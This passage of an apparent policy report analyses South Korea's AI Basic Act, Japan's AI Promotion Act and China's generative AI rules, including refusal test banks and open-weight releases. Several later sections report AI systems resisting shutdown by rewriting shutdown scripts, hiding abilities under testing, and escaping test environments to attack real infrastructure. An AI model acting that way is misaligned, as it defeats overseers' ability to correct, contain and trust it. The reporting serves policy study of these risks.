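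Only the first condition, the compute threshold, can be checked by calculation. A developer whose model has crossed it can still argue that its technology is no longer the most advanced, or that the risk is not broad enough. The other Korean conditions can only remove models from the list, whereas the European Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below its own threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore exempt from the Korean safety duties, however capable it is.

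The act also applies to companies abroad whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office must name a local representative if it has at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in worldwide revenue, 10 billion won in Korean AI revenue, or a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the safety results to the ministry and can ask it whether a system is high-impact. The company is legally responsible if its representative breaks the rules.

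### Which models are covered

The Guardian reported in January 2026 that South Korean officials acknowledged that no model yet met the threshold. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the Korean figure. Officials may have had no confirmed figure to act on, since developers rarely publish them, or they may have thought that Grok 4 did not meet one of the other conditions.

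Several models released since then have probably crossed the threshold too, but the ministry does not appear to have said that any of them are covered. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*, citing the Korea Herald, reported that only a few of the most advanced systems were expected to face the safety duties.

Korean developers have little to fear from the threshold for now. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the country's largest models at the start of 2026, has 519 billion parameters but uses only about 33 billion of them for each token. The company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens:

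6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a fiftieth of the threshold. The safety duties would therefore fall almost entirely on American companies, and perhaps later on Chinese ones. This may have made them easier for Korean politicians to accept. It also means the ministry will have to enforce them against companies whose staff and computers are mostly abroad.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described the safety duties as a world first. South Korea may well be the first single country to adopt such duties, but the EU's duties for models with systemic risk began more than five months earlier.

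### Small fines, and a year without them

The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,400. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much every 32 seconds. California can fine a developer almost 50 times as much for a first violation.

The ministry can fine a company for three things: failing to tell users that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, failing to name a local representative, and ignoring a ministry order. Failing to assess a very large model's risks is not one of them, so the ministry would have to investigate and order the developer to correct the failure before it could fine the developer for disobeying.

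The ministry's power to order a company to stop breaking the law is more useful to it than the fine. Officials can also demand documents and enter a company's premises, and most large companies would rather comply than openly defy the government of a country where they want customers.

For now the ministry has mostly agreed not to use these powers. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the grace period covers investigations as well as fines and will last at least a year, until 22 January 2027 or later. The ministry can make exceptions for serious cases, such as deaths or grave violations of people's rights. It has also opened a support desk for businesses.

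The ministry said it wanted to limit confusion in the market and described its approach as the "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a guide for lawyers, adds that the ministry prioritized industrial growth over punishing companies.

A one-year grace period is reasonable for a small company working out whether its recruitment tool is high-impact, because the final decree and guidelines appeared only shortly before the act took effect. It is much harder to justify for frontier developers, because they are few and rich, and most already write similar safety reports for the EU and California. The ministry could have delayed every fine and still asked these developers for their risk assessments.

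### Complaints from companies and from civil society

Start-ups complained that the Act's terms were vague and that compliance was expensive. In late 2025, the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups and found that only about 2% had a proper plan for complying. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published by ITIF, an American think tank that usually favours light regulation, criticised the Act for definitions broad enough to cover ordinary tools. The paper recommended that officials judge how systems perform instead of collecting reports about process.

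The act is still vague about which companies it binds. It covers those that "provide" AI, but a bank that builds its own AI to decide who gets a loan could be seen as providing only loans. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in November 2026 that such a bank might conclude it had no duties under the act, and so need not tell applicants that AI had assessed them (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Applicants who do not know about the AI can hardly challenge it. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not say the reading was correct.

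Two weeks earlier, the Federation of Korean Industries had made the opposite complaint. According to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026), it asked for 19 changes to the law and objected that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as AI offered to customers. Both complaints come from the same unclear word. The ministry could deal with most of the problem by exempting internal tools that don't affect people outside the company. This would exempt a tool that summarises staff documents but not one that decides who gets a loan.

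Civil society groups thought the act offered people too little protection. The day after it took effect, the human rights lawyers' group Minbyun and others pointed out that the "users" it protects are often the hospitals, banks and public bodies that operate AI, rather than the patients or applicants affected by its decisions. They also objected that the act bans no uses of AI, whereas the EU bans some, such as social scoring. Under the act, people affected by AI should be able to get a meaningful explanation of a result where this is technically and reasonably possible, but this is a general principle, and there is no fine for violating it.

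Their criticism is stronger than the companies', because the ministry can reduce a start-up's uncertainty with guidelines and answers to individual questions but cannot create a right to compensation that way. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, told the November seminar that the act deals inadequately with redress for victims and with how developers and operators should share liability. He also urged legislators to assess the costs and benefits of any new rule before adding it.

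### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act is lighter still, with no penalties and no compute threshold. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It set up an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and calls for companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then offer guidance and advice. A company that ignores the advice breaks no AI law, though existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright still apply. Because the act barely purports to control frontier developers, it is less likely than South Korea's to mislead the public into thinking that they are under control.

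### What a barely enforced law is worth

South Korea now has a legal basis for regulating AI safety that Britain still lacks. If the ministry decides that the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is too high, it can propose a new decree rather than a new bill. When the grace period ends, it can also begin using its powers to investigate and give orders.

The act also gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a basis in statute, which neither AISI nor the American CAISI has, but this does not guarantee the institute enough money or staff. The institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research laboratory. By October 2026 it was building a national system for evaluating AI safety, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*.

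The ministry's proposed 2027 budget gives 27.4 billion won (about $19 million) to AI safety and trust, which includes work on deepfakes and ethics as well as testing. It gives 224 times as much, 6.149 trillion won, to AI performance and infrastructure, according to figures that Lee Ju-hee of the governing Democratic Party obtained and 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the larger sum includes 3.85 trillion won for servers, and testing a model costs far less than buying the chips to train one. Without the servers, the ratio would be about 84 to 1. Safety spending is due to rise by 36%, and spending on performance and infrastructure by 116%.

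OpenAI's late report of the Medicare breach in Australia suggests that the reporting channel could be the most useful part of the act. A representative in Seoul would at least give officials someone to contact, and a developer covered by the safety duties would have to tell the minister how it monitors accidents. However, the act sets no deadline for reporting a particular accident, and officials receive no safety results through the channel while no model is covered.

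People may wrongly believe that the government is supervising frontier models. A minister can point to a law with safety duties, and a developer can truthfully say that it complies, even though the duties do not apply to any of its models. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, made a similar criticism of the draft decree in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. The ministry could reduce this risk without fining anybody by publishing a list of the models it has checked against the three conditions and explaining why each one is or is not covered.

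On balance, South Korea is better off with the act than without it, because writing a decree or starting an investigation takes much less time than passing a law. But so far the benefit is mostly potential, and realizing it depends on a ministry that has strong reasons to put growth first. Some legislators already want to go further. Members of the Assembly introduced nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. That could cover dangerous models below the act's compute threshold.

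The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in September that South Korea had no room to slow AI down, though he also wanted brakes that work (안). He argued that slowing down means something different for a country that is catching up than for one in the lead. In November the government said it would rely first on the Basic Act and other existing laws, and write separate laws only for gaps such as defence, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다* (2026).

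## China's rules for generative AI

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from draft to entry into force. China is ahead of countries that depend on slow legislatures in controlling what chatbots say, but it has mostly published guidance on the dangers of frontier models. It has also been planning a general AI law since 2023 without releasing a draft. This suggests that slow legislatures are not the main obstacle to regulating AI safety.

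### Four months from draft to force

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and polices online content, released its draft rules less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. In July, the CAC and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called this "an unusually quick turnaround". Agencies can issue this type of regulation themselves, so the legislature did not have to vote.

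The final version was much softer than the draft. According to Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the agencies dropped a requirement to check users' real identities and a restriction on profiling them. The draft had also made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, but in the final version the agencies asked them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy.

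The most important change was to the scope. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* explains that the measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This protects research, but it also exempts models that a company is still testing internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The Future of Privacy Forum found that the CAC had a less prominent role in the final text. The planning agency and the science and industry ministries also signed it. They want Chinese AI companies to grow, and their involvement probably explains some of the softening.

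The agencies could move quickly because they already had most of what they needed. Rules in force since March 2022 required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Further rules in January 2023 required labels on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated media such as deepfakes. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* describes how both sets of rules built the algorithm registry that later became central to Chinese AI governance. In 2023 the drafters used the same registry for generative AI and kept the same criterion for which companies had to register.

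The earlier deep synthesis rules had taken much longer. Face-swap videos alarmed the Chinese public, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces how that concern moved through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020, while regulators relied on stopgap measures. The rules took effect more than two years after that. Most of the work was therefore done before the four months of 2023.

### What a company files

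A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public applies to the cyberspace office of its province. It submits a safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Local officials check the file and try out the model, then pass the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China in Beijing. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model needs only a simpler local registration.

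The number of registered services has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed the national process in 2025, bringing the total to 748. By 28 February 2026 the total had reached 796, and another 481 apps were registered locally, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

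Few of the registered models are frontier models. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counted 201 registered models in the capital, of which 109 were versions of models already registered. Officials use the registry mainly to supervise every AI service that interacts with the public, including chatbots for tourism and schools.

Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down unregistered services, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content. Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges against the founder of the service Alien Chat over AI-generated pornography.

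### Questions a model must refuse, and questions it must answer

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) describes the tests in detail. This national standard, in force since November 2025, is only recommended, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) finds that it serves in practice as the benchmark for registering a large model. Each company has to build three banks of questions and update them at least once a month. The pass marks for refusals given below come from the 2024 technical document on which the standard is based.

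| Question bank | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out unacceptable content | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. It has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, as well as gender, age and health. Companies therefore have to build a model that discusses Chinese politics in an approved way, which is harder than building a keyword filter. They also need a keyword filter, with at least 10,000 keywords and weekly updates.

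An answer fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

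None of the 31 names help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or a model that escapes its developer's control. An examiner could perhaps fail a model that gave instructions for growing a pathogen, because endangering someone's health is on the list. But a bank of the minimum size needs only 20 questions on that risk, which is 1% of the total:

20 ÷ 2,000 = 0.01

If the test sample has the same proportions as the bank, a model could answer all of those questions dangerously and lose one percentage point, and the pass mark allows it to lose ten. An overall score is a reasonable measure of how often a chatbot says something offensive, but like any average failure rate, it is a poor measure of rare and catastrophic dangers.

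The tests are less able to assess loss of control, because their questions show what a model says but reveal little about what an agent does when it has tools and a network connection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) similarly finds that China's rules cover AI output more completely than any other country's, but cover agents "not at all".

The standard also requires companies to check their models for backdoors, monitor users' inputs for attacks and repeat their safety assessments after important updates. In a preface to its translation of the standard, the American research centre CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

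### Guidance on frontier dangers

Chinese officials know about these gaps. The standards committee TC260, working under the CAC's guidance, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces an interview in which the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained how the versions differ. The first focused on flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use. The 2025 revision paid more attention to wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics, and added principles for trustworthy AI. The 2026 version covers agents at much greater length, because models can now carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

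TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses loss of control as directly as anything a Western government has published. It describes models that rewrote a script meant to shut them down, models that hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The framework calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, but it also calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority".

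The framework is not binding, so a developer that ignores its advice on loss of control does not break any rule. But Wen described it as a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, which gives companies a reason to follow it, particularly if they need the CAC's approval for their next product.

The amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20, quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security regulation" for AI. The provision gives agencies a firmer basis for future rules, but it places the duty on the state and sets no particular test for developers.

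The general AI law has moved much more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft among its priorities for 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023), and did so again in 2024. Its 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only legislative work on the healthy development of AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the National People's Congress, the legislature, kept AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026. Scholars have written several model laws, one of which would create a dedicated regulator and require licences for high-risk activities.

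The planning agency promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Such a law would have to settle which agency is in charge and how heavily to burden the industry, questions that have delayed legislation elsewhere too.

Most of the binding rules from 2026 were again narrow. One regulates AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final text bans virtual partners for minors but softens several other requirements. A companion service with a million registered users must also undergo a security assessment.

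TC260 is drafting a mandatory national standard for agents. The Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to liability for generative AI software, so a victim must show both that harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the official commentary places a greater duty of care on the developers and providers of more autonomous systems.

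Frontier developers have to register their public services, label what their models generate and follow the rules for particular products. The published rules do not appear to require them to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, or to show that they can contain it, before they release it.

### Open weights and the limits of registration

Registration works because a company runs the service and officials can order it to stop. It works much less well once a developer has published the model's weights. The rules don't cover someone who downloads the weights in another country, because that person isn't using a public service in China, and they exempt a Chinese company that runs the model only for its own staff. The CAC can remove a Chinese chatbot built on a dangerous open-weight model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. British MPs have raised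 the same concern about models that reach Britain from abroad.

The governance framework acknowledges that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety group, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's filters active and 40% without them. Those filters run on the provider's servers, so people who download the weights don't get them.

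Beijing has strong reasons to let developers release open-weight models. Chinese developers have gained users around the world through these releases, and President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries must "encourage open source". But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also asked for security and controllability in the same speech. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

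That same month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the best models. A proposal for AI export controls followed in October. Officials seem to have aimed more to protect Chinese technology than to protect foreigners from it. Such controls would keep new models from some dangerous users abroad but would not make the models safer for people in China.

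For now the developers decide. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes how it assigns a new model to one of three levels in each area:

- L1: weaker than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can release the weights after ordinary safety checks.
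- L2: at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the frontier models that companies offer only as a service. The weights need further risk analysis and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- L3: at or beyond that frontier. DeepSeek must also show a sufficient margin of safety below its red lines.

DeepSeek tests the weights without the filters on its servers, which is the right test for a model that anyone can download. Comparing the model with existing ones also makes some sense, because withholding a weaker model protects nobody if a stronger one is already available. But this comparison means the least cautious developer sets the standard for the others. Once a competitor publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next one may drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer.

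Another developer, MiniMax, found that its new M4 model could escape a test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. The company left some capabilities out of the public release and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) quotes an expert who calls such restrictions "self-initiated". If so, the companies are making voluntary commitments much like those of American developers, though in China it is difficult to tell whether a step is voluntary or officials have privately requested it.

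### Speed or control

China's record can be read as a success for narrow rules that agencies replace often. Officials regulated recommendation algorithms, then synthetic media, chatbots, labels for AI-generated content and AI companions, each time reusing what they had already built. An agency can change a rule that turns out badly without amending a statute. Wen calls this approach "small, fast steps", and it is a good answer to the pacing problem. Other governments could copy part of it by giving a regulator broad powers once and letting it write the details.

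The alternative explanation is that the rules work because the state already controls the companies. A Chinese developer cannot credibly threaten to leave its home market, and the leading American chatbots are not officially available there. Sheehan reports in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that some people in Washington go further and argue that the rules are unimportant because the Communist Party can ignore them. That seems too strong, since the agencies would have had little reason to soften the 2023 measures or the 2026 companion rules if the text made no difference to companies.

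It is also easier to test whether a model meets this goal. An official who reads a chatbot's answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown can tell immediately whether it is acceptable in China. It is harder to tell whether a model would help a patient attacker or resist being shut down.

Frontier safety is better evidence of which explanation matters more. The same agencies have the same control over companies and revise their frontier safety guidance every year, but they have not turned it into binding tests for catastrophic risks. Fast rule-making evidently does not produce a reliable test, and control over companies does not help much when the government also wants them to catch up with their American rivals. The mandatory standard for agents could change this if TC260 includes a containment test that developers can fail.
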